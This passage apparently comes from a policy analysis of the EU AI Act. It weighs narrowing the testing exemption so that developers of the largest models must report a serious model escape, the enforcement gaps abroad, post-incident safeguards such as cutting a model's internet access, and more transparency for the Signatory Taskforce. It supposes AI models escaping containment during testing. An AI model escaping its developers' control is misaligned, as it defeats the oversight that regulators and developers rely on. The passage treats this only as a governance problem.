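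Legislators could also limit the exemption for testing, so that companies training the largest models would have to report a serious escape even if they never planned to sell the model. A computing threshold would spare most universities and start-ups. But another amendment so soon after the Omnibus could reopen other parts of the Act, and the EU would have trouble enforcing the reporting duty against a company that tests its models abroad and sells nothing in Europe. Pandit's suggestion is easier under the existing law. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

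The easiest change would be to open up the Signatory Taskforce. The Office could publish fuller minutes and let a few members of the Advisory Forum or the scientific panel attend, except when a company needs to discuss a trade secret or an unfixed security flaw. Companies might speak less freely in front of critics, and some useful conversations would probably move to private meetings. But outsiders could still see what the companies had asked for before the Office published its guidance.
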